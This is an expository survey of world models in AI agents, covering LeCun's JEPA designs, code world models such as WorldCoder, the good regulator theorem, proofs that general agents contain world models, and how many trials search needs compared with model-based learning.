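The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands. People design and review the world model used to judge it, and the policy doesn't have to use that same model. The proof is about the model, so if the model is wrong, a valid proof may not hold for the real grid. To address this, Dalrymple proposes letting the model include several rival hypotheses, and ranges of probabilities where experts can't justify a single number. This helps only if one of the hypotheses is close to the truth, which is plausible for a grid but much less plausible for an assistant that might be asked to do anything.

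### Designing the learner and the format

Mayer wants people to write the algorithms of intelligence and the system to learn the facts. He is currently asking how a program could discover useful structure in experience, both within a single scene (that "tree" is a useful concept) and in how one scene turns into another (that "grab the object" is a useful action to plan with). He would use the finished system for one narrow but decisive task, such as uploading a human mind. So far this is a research agenda, and nobody has its central algorithm.

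Lake and his colleagues would have designers build in more. They argue that children have "start-up software" early in life, including some intuitive physics (objects persist and don't pass through each other) and some intuitive psychology (other people have goals). They take no position on whether it comes from evolution or early learning. People then learn by quickly building causal models from parts they already have.

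The best working example for advocates of designed world models is a 2015 program that learns handwritten characters. It represents each character as a small program for moving a pen, made up of strokes, parts of strokes and the relations between them. The researchers designed this format, and the program learned from a few dozen alphabets what typical strokes look like. After seeing one example of a new character, it could recognise other examples and write its own. Characters are an unusually easy case, though, because people already knew that they are drawn with pens.

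LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was at Meta when he wrote his paper, designs the arrangement of the parts and leaves most of what is in them to learning. His agent has six modules:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- **The world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts what would follow from a sequence of actions.
- **The cost module** rates states by how bad they are. One half of it, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired and covers things like pain and hunger. The other half, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost.
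- **The actor** proposes actions.
- **Short-term memory** stores states together with their costs.
- **The configurator** sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

Suppose this agent is driving towards a bend. Perception turns the camera images into an estimate of the state *s*₀, which includes the car's speed and the shape of the road, and the cost module stores the immediate cost of being in that state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, perhaps holding the current speed. The world model predicts the states that follow, in which the car slides off the road, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then changes the sequence to lower the total, and the cycle repeats until the actor settles on braking before the bend. The agent carries out only the first action or two, then estimates the new state and plans again. Memory keeps the states and costs so that the critic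 can train on them later.

Engineers have controlled machines in roughly this way since the 1950s, under the name model-predictive control. In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, Dawid and LeCun (2023) identify the learned world model as the main difference. They also distinguish the scheme from reinforcement learning because every module is differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted cost. The agent can therefore improve a plan by gradient descent without trying anything in the real world.

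Planning like this is slow, and LeCun's agent has only one world model, so it can plan for only one task at a time. He therefore includes a faster mode, in which a policy chooses an action directly from the state. The agent trains this policy to imitate the results of its slow planning. The policy can also supply an initial plan for the slow mode to refine.

In LeCun's design, people specify the modules, the connections between them, the training objectives and the intrinsic cost, while the agent learns perception, the world model, the critic and the policy. LeCun prefers specifying an objective to programming behaviour because programmed behaviour breaks when conditions change. Sutton could accept much of this, since the agent still has to discover space, objects and other agents for itself.

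### Models written as code

A language model can also write the world model as a program. Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder*, built an agent that works in small worlds of grids, keys and doors. It goes through the following loop:

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and records the state before each action, the action, and the state and reward that followed.
2. A language model writes Python functions that predict the next state and the reward.
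3. The agent runs these functions on everything it has recorded. If a prediction is wrong, the language model gets the mismatch and revises the code.
4. Once the code fits the record, a planner uses it to look for actions that lead to a reward, and the agent carries them out. Any surprise goes into the record and starts another revision.

A program can fit everything the agent has observed and still mislead it. If the agent has walked into a locked door ten times and has never opened one, a program in which doors never open fits all ten observations. But an agent relying on that program would conclude that the room behind the door is out of reach and stop trying. Tang and his co-authors therefore require the program to predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. The language model then has to guess how the door might open, perhaps with the key in the corner, and the agent tests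 the guess by trying it.

Dainese, Merler and colleagues (2024) use the name "code world models" for programs of this kind in *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their system starts from a written description of an environment and a few recorded runs instead of exploring for itself. It searches through possible programs as a chess program searches through moves. At each step the language model can write more code, improve code that predicts badly or repair code that crashes, and the system spends more effort on versions that score well. The finished program then goes to an ordinary planner. (Meta's CWM, a 2025 language model trained to predict what code does when it runs, shares the name but is a different thing.)

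Here people design the loop, the planner, the programming language and how the program represents a state. The agent supplies the rest, drawing heavily on the language model's training data. The loop is search in Flint's terms, but it produces an explicit world model that a programmer can correct line by line.

The method needs a world that a program can easily describe. WorldCoder's agent gets each state as a list of objects and their positions, and it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In a kitchen, an agent gets no such list, and the same action can have different results. Someone would first have to turn camera images into a list of objects, which is a large part of the problem the other proposals are meant to solve.

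### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes argued to Mayer that either programmers type in facts such as the colour of tyres, which is impractical, or a learner fills the world model with unlabelled entries. He worried that, in the second case, the agent's goals will have to refer to these entries, and it is hard to tell what they mean or how they will apply in new situations.

Cyc is the best evidence that entering the facts by hand is impractical. Its staff wrote 25 million statements in 2,000 person-years, or about 50 per person per working day. That is a respectable pace, but after four decades it wasn't enough. Byrnes expected Lenat and Dalrymple to disagree with him on this point. Dalrymple has some reason to, because he limits the model to one domain at a time and lets AI systems do much of the drafting. A model of an electricity grid can leave out the colour of tyres, but an agent that has to cross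 any street in any city needs a model that isn't limited in this way.

Mayer and LeCun accept a learned model and the unlabelled entries that come with it. Mayer thinks good design can at least make those entries tidier. He compares this to the programming rule against "goto", a command that jumps to another line. That rule makes programs easier to follow, whatever they do. Mayer hopes for similar rules about how a learner may store knowledge, but he hasn't said what they would be.

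The dilemma applies to LeCun too, even though his main aim is an agent that learns efficiently, which doesn't require anyone to read its model. His hard-wired intrinsic cost takes its input from learned perception, so a term that makes the agent averse to human pain must be tied to whichever learned entries represent that pain. The designers can fix the term forever and still not know what it responds to, which is Byrnes's worry about goals.

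The start-up software that Lake and his colleagues describe would avoid part of the problem, because people would build in the categories of object, force and goal with labels attached. To represent a concept that nobody planned for, such as a mortgage, the agent would have to combine labelled entries or create an unlabelled one.

Code world models come closest to avoiding both hand-entered facts and unlabelled entries. Nobody has to type in facts such as tyres being black, because the language model that writes the program learned them in training, and it gives its variables names like "has_key". However, the unlabelled entries still exist in the language model's weights. A name can also mislead, because nothing forces a variable called "has_key" to track the key correctly. But a programmer can check whether it does far more easily than they could find where a neural network represents the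 key. Whether a model full of unlabelled entries would defeat the purpose of designing one depends on how much of it people need to read.

Apart from those written as code, most current world models let users inspect very little. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) surveys 200 works published up to June 2026, 163 of which introduce a system. Only six of those systems let a user query the state of objects or physical parameters while the model is running. In a physics engine, by contrast, a user can look up the position and mass of any object.

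### LeCun's programme and its rivals in late 2026

Wang and colleagues distinguish three routes to learned world models. Latent-dynamics models, such as the Dreamer series, compress observations into a compact state and predict how that state changes. Generative video models predict the observations themselves. Joint-embedding prediction, which LeCun favours, predicts an abstract description of the next observation rather than the observation itself. Of the 163 systems they surveyed, 100 used autoregressive or diffusion models, the standard methods for generating images and video, while 29 belonged to the latent-dynamics family and only five used joint-embedding prediction. The survey left out work on representations that doesn't involve actions, so these numbers understate the size of LeCun's school. Researchers have also begun to borrow methods across the routes.

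Video models can look very realistic, but objects in them still vanish without cause, and the same action can have different effects at different times. LeCun's objection to them is more basic. Nobody can predict every leaf on a tree, and as Dawid and LeCun explain, a network that has to give a single prediction will average the possible futures into a blur. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, uses an encoder *E* to turn each observation *o* into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a predictor *F* to guess the next embedding. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

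$$\lVert F(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The encoder can leave out the leaves, since leaving out whatever is unpredictable lowers the error. But if *E* gives every observation the same embedding, prediction is perfect but the embeddings are useless. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it by adding a term to the training loss, for instance one that forces the embeddings to spread out. In tests reported in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026), predicting embeddings held up better than predicting raw inputs when the observations were unpredictable.

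To plan, the agent looks for actions whose predicted final embedding is close to the embedding of a goal image. This works badly when the agent has to move away from the goal first. For example, a robot moving a cup has to lift it before the scene looks any more like the goal image. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from Meta and several universities, tested a planner on a real robot arm with cups and boxes. With one world model, the planner never succeeded. Adding a second world model, which predicts in longer steps and gives subgoals to the first, raised the success rate to 70% with the cup and 60% with the box, over 50 trials each.

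The main alternatives for such tasks are direct policies, large networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements without a separate world model. In the same tests, the best of them, π0.5, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. The planner was trained on much less data. The comparison is only rough, though, because the planner received a picture of the goal while π0.5 received a sentence.

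In October 2026 LeCun's group published a system closer to the hierarchy he had sketched in 2022. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with several levels, each with its own embedding and each predicting further ahead than the one below. On a simulated task in which a four-legged "ant" crosses a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The researchers did not specify what each level should represent. The higher levels kept information about the ant's position but not its legs, because leg movements are too fast to predict far ahead. No entry in the embeddings was labelled "position", so the researchers learned this by training separate networks to read them.

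The abstraction did not appear everywhere. In tasks where a robot pushes or lifts things, no part of the scene changes much faster than the rest, and the higher levels discarded little. In footage of real robots, the background was easier to predict than the robot, so the encoder kept the background and discarded the robot, and planning failed completely. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by also training the system to infer the action between two successive states, which requires keeping track of the robot. They have so far scored its plans only against recordings, and have not let it control a physical robot. The system also covers only part of the 2022 design. Its goal is an image, and it has no configurator or hard-wired drives.

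In *CriticJEPA* (2026), Liu, Fang and colleagues at Tsinghua University and elsewhere reran the system and averaged 72% on the maze, close to the original figure. But different runs of the same model solved different tasks, and three runs between them solved 46 of the 50. The researchers traced this inconsistency to the step in which the planner improves its actions by gradient descent. The first ten adjustments reduced both the predicted error and the actual error when the simulated ant carried out the actions. Over the next eighty, the predicted error kept falling but the actual error stayed level or rose slightly, because the planner had started finding actions whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

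This is a familiar problem with search, here occurring inside a designed agent. The model was still fairly good at comparing plans that resembled its training data, so Liu and colleagues trained a network to propose sensible plans and used the world model mainly to choose among them. This worked better and took less computation. It also relies more on something like a policy, which LeCun had allowed for by letting the fast mode draft plans for the slow one.

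Two other papers question whether distance between embeddings is a good measure of progress. In *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026), planners that relied on this distance failed more often when the goal was further away, and at forty steps they failed in 38–52% of trials on a task with a cup. The embeddings mixed tipped cups with upright ones, so a plan that knocked the cup over could look nearly finished. This happened with all three standard methods of preventing collapse.

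*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes encoders that avoid collapse but still leave out physical quantities needed for planning. Training the encoder to include those quantities improved both prediction and planning, especially when data was scarce. Someone has to choose the quantities and supply their true values, so the fix brings back some of the labels that LeCun's approach was meant to avoid.

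## The view that search produces world models by itself

Sutton and LeCun disagree about how much of an agent's world model people should design. A third view holds that much of this disagreement is unnecessary, because a search for agents that are good at enough different things will produce a world model whether or not anyone planned one. Defenders of the opposite view include the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot can keep observing and reacting to its surroundings without storing a description of them. If he is right, search could produce very capable agents with no world model.

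### The good regulator theorem

The best-known early attempt to settle this by proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in some system. The system's event *s* and the regulator's action *r* together determine an outcome *z*. They called regulation successful when it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

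$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log p(z)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* uses the usual example of a thermostat, where *s* is the weather, *r* is the heater setting and *z* is the indoor temperature. Suppose that on mild days the low setting gives 20°C and the high setting gives 25°C, and the thermostat sometimes uses one and sometimes the other. The indoor temperature would be more predictable if it always used the setting that leads to the more common outcome. So an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. It may mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but this has no benefit, and the simplest optimal regulator doesn't do it. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, *r* = *h*(*s*).

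The theorem proves only this. Conant and Ashby called the function *h* a model of the system, and concluded that the brain must model its environment. They added that nobody has to build the model deliberately, since it may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". This remark is an early version of the third view, that search produces world models by itself.

The proof supports much less than the paper's title suggests. If the house is so well insulated that the low setting gives 20°C in any weather, the best thermostat is one stuck on low. Its action is a constant function of the weather, so by Conant and Ashby's definition it is a model of the weather. Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because a thermostat that keeps the house at a steady 5°C does as well as one that keeps it at 20°C.

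John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a further objection in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The theorem shows that the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first inferred the system's state and then chose a response, but it doesn't show that anything like this happens inside the regulator. Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator has to store what it has learned before it is given one of many possible goals. If the goals are varied enough, it has to keep all the relevant information it has about the system.

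Researchers in artificial life, who build simple lifelike systems in software and robots, have also made many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take these systems as a sign that the 1970 theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its restricted set-up. They defend a different version, in which an observer can interpret a successful agent as having beliefs about its environment, although those beliefs may be trivial.

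### Agents that can pursue many goals

A newer theorem also relies on variety in the agent's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. Their proof includes a method for extracting that model from the agent's choices.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability *P*ₛₛ′(*a*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ never changes, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent can see which state it is in and doesn't choose its actions at random.

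A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. Each subgoal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step, or eventually. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

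The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to some depth, it only has to satisfy

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

where π ranges over all possible policies. This is a regret bound, a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and the failure rate δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The bound doesn't depend on how anyone trained the agent or what is inside it.

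### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the maze robot from earlier reaches a wet square, where an attempt to move north succeeds 70% of the time. An engineer doesn't know this figure, but she can give the robot goals and watch its first move. She tells it to visit the wet square ten times and try to go north each time. The robot meets the goal if it first moves east and then succeeds at most *k* times, or if it first moves west and then succeeds more than *k* times.

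The robot can't affect how often it slips. All it can do is bet on the more likely result, and it has to place the bet with its first move, before it can experiment. The best bet depends on *k*:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | West |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | West |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | East |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | East |

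The engineer raises *k* one step at a time until the robot switches from west to east. A perfect robot switches at *k* = 7, and dividing this by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may take the worse bet whenever it is at least half as likely to pay off as the better one. It can therefore switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the estimate can range from 0.6 to 0.8.

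More attempts give a better estimate. Writing *P* for the true probability and *P̂* for the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt adds two subgoals and the opening move adds one. On the wet square, the error is at most about 0.14 for a perfect robot and 0.2 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. With 1,000 attempts, the bound for the second robot falls to 0.02. If the engineer repeats this for every combination of state, action and next state, she recovers a model that can simulate the whole maze. For each combination, the robot only has to be competent at about *n* bets of this kind, not at every goal of that depth.

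The bound is much weaker for rare events. If the robot breaks a wheel on one attempt in a thousand, the error after ten attempts can be 0.01, which is ten times the probability of the accident. So a robot can meet the requirement even if it has not learned that the accident can happen, though this may be the accident the engineer most wants to know about.

The result also doesn't hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Suppose every goal concerns the state right after the first action. A perfect agent then needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. It would move north whether north worked 90% of the time and every other action 80%, or north worked 30% of the time and every other action 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can determine any transition probability from such an agent's choices. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that pursues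 only one goal, like the Q-learning robot described earlier, because an engineer can't give it new bets.

The researchers tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents first learned by wandering randomly for 500 to 10,000 steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 with the least experience and the shallowest goals, and 0.03 with the most experience and deep goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. However, these agents chose their actions by planning with a world model that the researchers had built into them. The extraction method did not use that model, so the experiment is a fair test of extraction, but it is not evidence that search produces a world model in agents that were not given one.

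Better evidence for this view comes from looking inside trained networks. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. But a record of where the pieces are would not count as a world model for Richens and colleagues, who require a prediction of what will follow from a move.

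### Randomness, poor sight and patchy knowledge

Real agents often act partly at random, and few can see everything that matters. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to both cases. The theorem applies to an agent that acts partly at random only if its failure rate is below one half, because an agent that flipped a fair coin before every bet would be right at least half as often as a perfect one while revealing nothing. Below that limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, though with a larger constant.

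The theorem also extends to robots with poor sight. Even in a maze where every square looks the same, so that the robot never knows where it is, a competent robot's bets still reveal the chance of slipping on the wet square. This works because the goals refer to the true squares and there is no time limit. A robot that wanders at random will eventually make its ten attempts without noticing, so it only needs to know which bet to place at the start. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the robot can see, it could be perfect without knowing any of these probabilities. Since a robot can learn only from what it sees, this limits what the result means for agents in practice.

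The same paper shows that the error shrinks faster with simpler goals, each offering only two alternatives. The engineer asks the robot to choose between several successes in a row and one or more failures in a row. On the wet square, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.34, a single failure has 0.3, and four successes in a row have 0.24, so a perfect robot prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes. These two choices alone show that the probability of success is between 0.68 and 0.73. With longer runs, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*. Increasing the depth from 100 to 400 cuts (log *n*)/*n* to about a third, but 1/√*n* only to half. The faster rate applies only to agents that don't act at random, and Cifuentes proves it only for failure rates below one half. For nearly perfect agents, the original paper had already shown that the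 error falls at about 1/*n*.

A harder problem for the theorem is that it assumes one failure rate for every goal up to a given depth. Richens and colleagues note that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals. But an agent that is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to complete each subgoal has less than 1% of the best agent's chance of completing 500 in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent can't keep to a fixed failure rate at every depth if it is deterministic and responds only to the current state and the goal.

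They therefore check one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they trained an agent from random wandering and identified the transitions it modelled accurately. When they put a key and a door at those transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. The agent often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check.

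This suggests that search will produce accurate knowledge only where an agent's success depends on it. It also makes extraction less useful, because the check needs the true probability from a simulator or recorded data. Lu and colleagues show that behaviour alone isn't enough, because if an agent does badly in the real maze, someone can invent a different maze in which the same behaviour would be sensible, and the agent's choices don't show which maze is real.

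### Where the model is

Even where the theorem applies in full, it concerns information that someone could recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the agent uses this information to plan. For example, a robot could look up its moves in an enormous table that lists the best action for every history and every goal. It would place every bet correctly, so an engineer could extract a complete model of the maze from it. But the table contains no predictions, and the robot never considers what its actions will lead to. In the terms used here, the robot has an implicit world model but no explicit one.

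Extraction also doesn't show what format the agent's knowledge is in. The engineer has to state her goals in terms of the environment's states, so she needs a list of those states before she starts. Such a list is easy to write for 20 states, but nobody has one for a kitchen. The method fills in the numbers in a format that people supply, and the agent itself could divide up the world quite differently.

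In some systems it isn't clear where a world model would be. Suppose a central computer sends out a fleet of robots each morning to collect a resource. Each robot follows a simple rule, such as going to a certain place and picking up what it finds. At night the computer keeps the rules whose robots collected the most and varies them for the next day. After a year the fleet is well adapted to the site. If the system contains a model of the site or does any planning, both are spread across the robots, the computer's selection rule and the site itself.

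This process is slow, so suppose an engineer speeds it up. The computer collects video from the robots and trains a network to predict how well a rule would do. It searches for rules with high predicted performance and sends out only those. The system now has an obvious world model, the predictor, and an obvious planning process, the search over rules. The engineer added both to save time, when the fleet was already doing its job without them.

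The theorem covers agents that can take on a new goal and do well without practising it. The first fleet pursues one goal, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. If its owner wanted a different resource, the fleet would have to spend months adapting again, using the site in place of a model, much as Brooks recommended.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. If so, designers are right that world models are needed, and training a policy directly doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the world works. Where that learning isn't feasible, no training method will produce an agent that can reliably carry out long plans. Supporters of search can reply that the proof allows any training method, including evolution, so nobody has to write the model or even decide that there should be one.

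The theorem shows that a widely competent agent would have a world model, but not that search will find such an agent. The agent needs the information in the model, and that need isn't an argument for building a separate component to hold it. Finding out whether a separate component helps takes experiments that require agents to keep an explicit model. Agents with many long-term goals do seem to need a world model, but someone still has to choose whether to build it as a separate component.

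### A learned model with an evolved controller

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber combined the two routes in *World Models* (2018). They designed a separate world model for their agent, trained it by gradient descent, and used evolution to train the part of the agent that chose actions. The agent drove a simulated car around a track. One network compressed each video frame into 32 numbers, and a second network, which had a memory, learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the car's action. Both networks learned, without any reward, from 10,000 drives in which the car acted at random.

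The controller was a simple formula with 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the two networks. It took in the compressed frame and the contents of the second network's memory, and set the steering, accelerator and brake. An evolutionary method tested populations of controllers and moved towards the ones that drove best. Evolution suited the controller because a drive gives only a total score, and 867 parameters are few enough to search without a gradient.

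The finished agent averaged 906 points over 100 drives, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. A controller that saw only the compressed frames averaged 632. The second network's memory apparently helped because a network that has learned to predict what comes next keeps track of things like speed, which a single frame doesn't show. The agent didn't plan by trying out actions in its model.

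In a second task, based on the video game Doom, the agent had to dodge fireballs. This time Ha and Schmidhuber evolved the controller entirely inside the learned model and then moved it to the real game. Some early controllers moved in ways that stopped the model's monsters from ever firing, which didn't work on the real ones. Liu and colleagues later found the same kind of failure in H-JEPA's planner. Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, which made its mistakes harder to exploit. The best controller then survived for about 1,100 time steps in the real game, above the 750 needed.

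In 2019 Daniel Freeman, Luke Metz and Ha tested whether a predictive model would appear if nobody trained it to predict. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, they randomly replaced the agent's observations with the output of a second network, and trained the whole system only to do well at its task. The second network still learned to roughly predict what the agent would have seen, because this helped the agent act when observations were missing. This is more direct evidence for the third view than the extraction experiments, although the researchers had provided a separate network for the model to form in.

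## How many trials each route needs

People who favour design often call it more efficient. They can mean that a designed agent learns from fewer trials, or that it needs less computation once it has learned. The first claim is about sample efficiency, which is how much performance an agent gains per trial or observation.

### Ten locked doors

A robot carries four keys and faces ten locked doors in a row. Each door opens with exactly one of the keys, and a wrong key ends the attempt and sends the robot back to the start. There are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible key sequences.

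Suppose the robot picks a whole sequence in advance and learns only whether it got through the last door. Its best strategy is to try sequences without repeating any, which takes about 524,288 attempts on average.

Now suppose the robot also learns how many doors it passed. A simple evolutionary search changes one randomly chosen key in the sequence and keeps the change if the robot gets at least as far as before. To get the robot further, the change has to be at the door where it is stuck (one chance in ten) and pick the right key from the other three (one chance in three), so each advance takes about 30 attempts. The key already in place at the next door is right a quarter of the time, so the robot needs only 7.5 advances on average, or about 225 attempts in total.

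A third robot gets the same reports but knows that each door has its own key, and it writes down which key failed at which door. On average, it tries 1.5 wrong keys per door, which makes 15 failed attempts, and succeeds on the 16th.

Graded feedback reduced the number of attempts by a factor of about 2,300, and the abstraction reduced it by a further factor of 14. Comparing the third robot with the first therefore credits the abstraction with the gain from feedback. Most of the factor of 14 comes from knowing where the fault is. A robot that always changed the key at the door that stopped it, but kept no record, would need about 23 attempts. Without the feedback, the abstraction doesn't reduce the number of attempts. A robot that knows each door has its own key, but learns only whether it reached the end, can't tell which key was wrong and still needs about 524,288 attempts.

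The abstraction helps less when the doors interact. Suppose two of the four keys open each door, but a chest behind the last door opens only if the robot used one particular sequence of ten keys.

| What the robot does | One key opens each door | Two keys open each door, one sequence wins |
|---|---|---|
| Tries whole sequences and learns only the final result | 524,288 | 524,288 |
| Changes one random key and learns how many doors it passed | 225 | about 3,600 |
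| Records which keys work at which door | 16 | about 525 |

The robot that keeps a record soon narrows the possibilities to the 1,024 (2^10) sequences that pass every door. Its record can't show which of these opens the chest, because that depends on how the keys combine, so it has to try about half of them. Its advantage over the random changes falls from a factor of 14 to about 7.

### Searching with nothing but scores

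The robot that changes one key at a time learns little from a failed attempt. Evolution strategies, a family of methods dating from the 1960s, get more information from each score. The modern version tests a group of random variations on the current parameters, then moves the parameters towards the variations that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

The earlier two-parameter model, whose error is (*a* − 3)² + (*b* + 1)², illustrates this. Near *a* = 0, *b* = 0, raising *a* reduces the error at a rate of 6 and raising *b* increases it at a rate of 2, so the best direction is (6, −2). One candidate shifts both parameters up by one small unit, which reduces the error by 4. Another shifts *a* down by one unit and *b* up by half a unit, which increases the error by 7. Multiplying each shift by its improvement (4 and −7) and averaging the results gives (5.5, 0.25). The value for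 *a* is close to 6, but the value for *b* should be −2. With more candidates, the average approaches (6, −2).

With *N* candidates, the usual update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad Z_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R}$$

where α is the step size and ε*ᵢ* is the random shift for candidate *i*, which the method multiplies by a small number σ before testing. *Zᵢ* is the candidate's reward *Rᵢ*, less the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

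The mistake about *b* becomes serious when there are many parameters, because each candidate still gets only one score. Suppose the reward is linear, with gradient *g* and *d* parameters, and the method multiplies each shift by the plain change in reward. The averaged update then has a variance of ‖*g*‖²/*N* in each of the *d* − 1 directions at right angles to the gradient, and 2‖*g*‖²/*N* along the gradient itself. Adding these up gives

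$$\text{total variance} = \frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert g\rVert^2$$

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) derives formulas for the normalised update that give the same ratio of noise to signal. To bring the noise down to the size of the gradient, the method needs about as many candidates as the model has parameters. A language model with seven billion parameters would need about seven billion trials for a single step.

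In *Evolvability* (2009), Leslie Valiant asked more generally which behaviours natural selection could reach in a reasonable number of generations. In his model, an organism is a rule that responds yes or no to its circumstances, and its performance is how closely it agrees on average with an ideal rule. Each generation has a limited number of mutations, and the performance of each is estimated from a limited number of experiences. Selection keeps a mutation that performs measurably better or, if there is none, one that performs about as well. A class of rules is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal while the numbers of generations, mutations and experiences grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

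Valiant proved that some useful rules are evolvable, such as "act when these particular signals are all present", at least when every combination of signals is equally common. Other rules are not evolvable, whatever the mutations are. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of certain switches are on, and the task is to find which of 100 switches count. A guess that is wrong about one switch matches the lamp exactly half the time, and so does a guess that is wrong about all of them, so performance can't be used to tell which guess is closer. But a learner that already knows the lamp follows an odd-or-even rule can write each observation as an equation and solve for the switches after little more than 100 random observations.

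Vitaly Feldman showed in 2008 that evolvability in this sense is equivalent to learning from estimates of how well candidate rules correlate with the right answers. So the limit arises because selection uses only average scores. It doesn't apply to what an organism learns during its life, although selection would first have to find an organism capable of that learning. It is also not an argument against search on problems where better guesses get better scores.

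### When a model saves trials

Model-free methods such as Q-learning learn from every step, not just from a final score. Whether adding a model still reduces the number of trials they need depends on the problem.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, proved that a model-based learner can need exponentially fewer trials than a model-free one. In the family of environments they constructed, where an episode lasts *H* steps, a model-based learner finds a nearly optimal policy in a number of trials that grows polynomially with *H*. Any model-free learner, as they define the term, needs a number that grows like 2^*H*, so ten more steps multiply it by about a thousand. With fewer trials, a model-free learner has at least a one in three chance, in some environment in the family, of ending with a policy that falls short of the best by half the maximum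 reward.

The environments in the proof have a structure much like the doors. A state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends on only one of the current variables. Ten variables with four possible values each give over a million states, but a 4 × 4 table of probabilities is enough to describe how each variable changes. The ten tables contain 160 numbers for each action and time step. A model-based learner that knows which variables affect which can fill in each table separately.

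The result depends on what each learner gets at the start. The model-based learner has a list of possible environments that includes the true one. The model-free learner has the best policies and value estimates for those environments, but it can observe a state only through the numbers those estimates assign to it, which can hide important differences between states. Sun and colleagues point out that a richer set of value estimates could reveal the state, in which case the lower bound would not apply. They also note that assuming the true model is on the list can be a much stronger assumption than the equivalent one for the model-free learner.

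The saving is smaller but still large in a classic control engineering problem, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the penalty is quadratic. Stephen Tu and Benjamin Recht (2019) compared an agent that estimates the linear function and calculates a controller from it with one that adjusts its controller directly from the penalties. On a simple family of these problems, the first agent needed fewer samples, by a factor that grows polynomially with the number of state variables and the length of an episode. It needed fewer because each step gave it more data to learn from. A drone with twelve state variables, for example, gets twelve numbers per step about how it moves but only one about how well it is doing.

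In small problems where the agent can list every state in a table, the gap nearly vanishes. Chi Jin and colleagues, in *Is Q-Learning Provably Efficient?* (2018), studied Q-learning with a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried. They measured regret, the total reward the agent loses by not acting optimally from the start, and showed that it grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{H^3 S A T}$$

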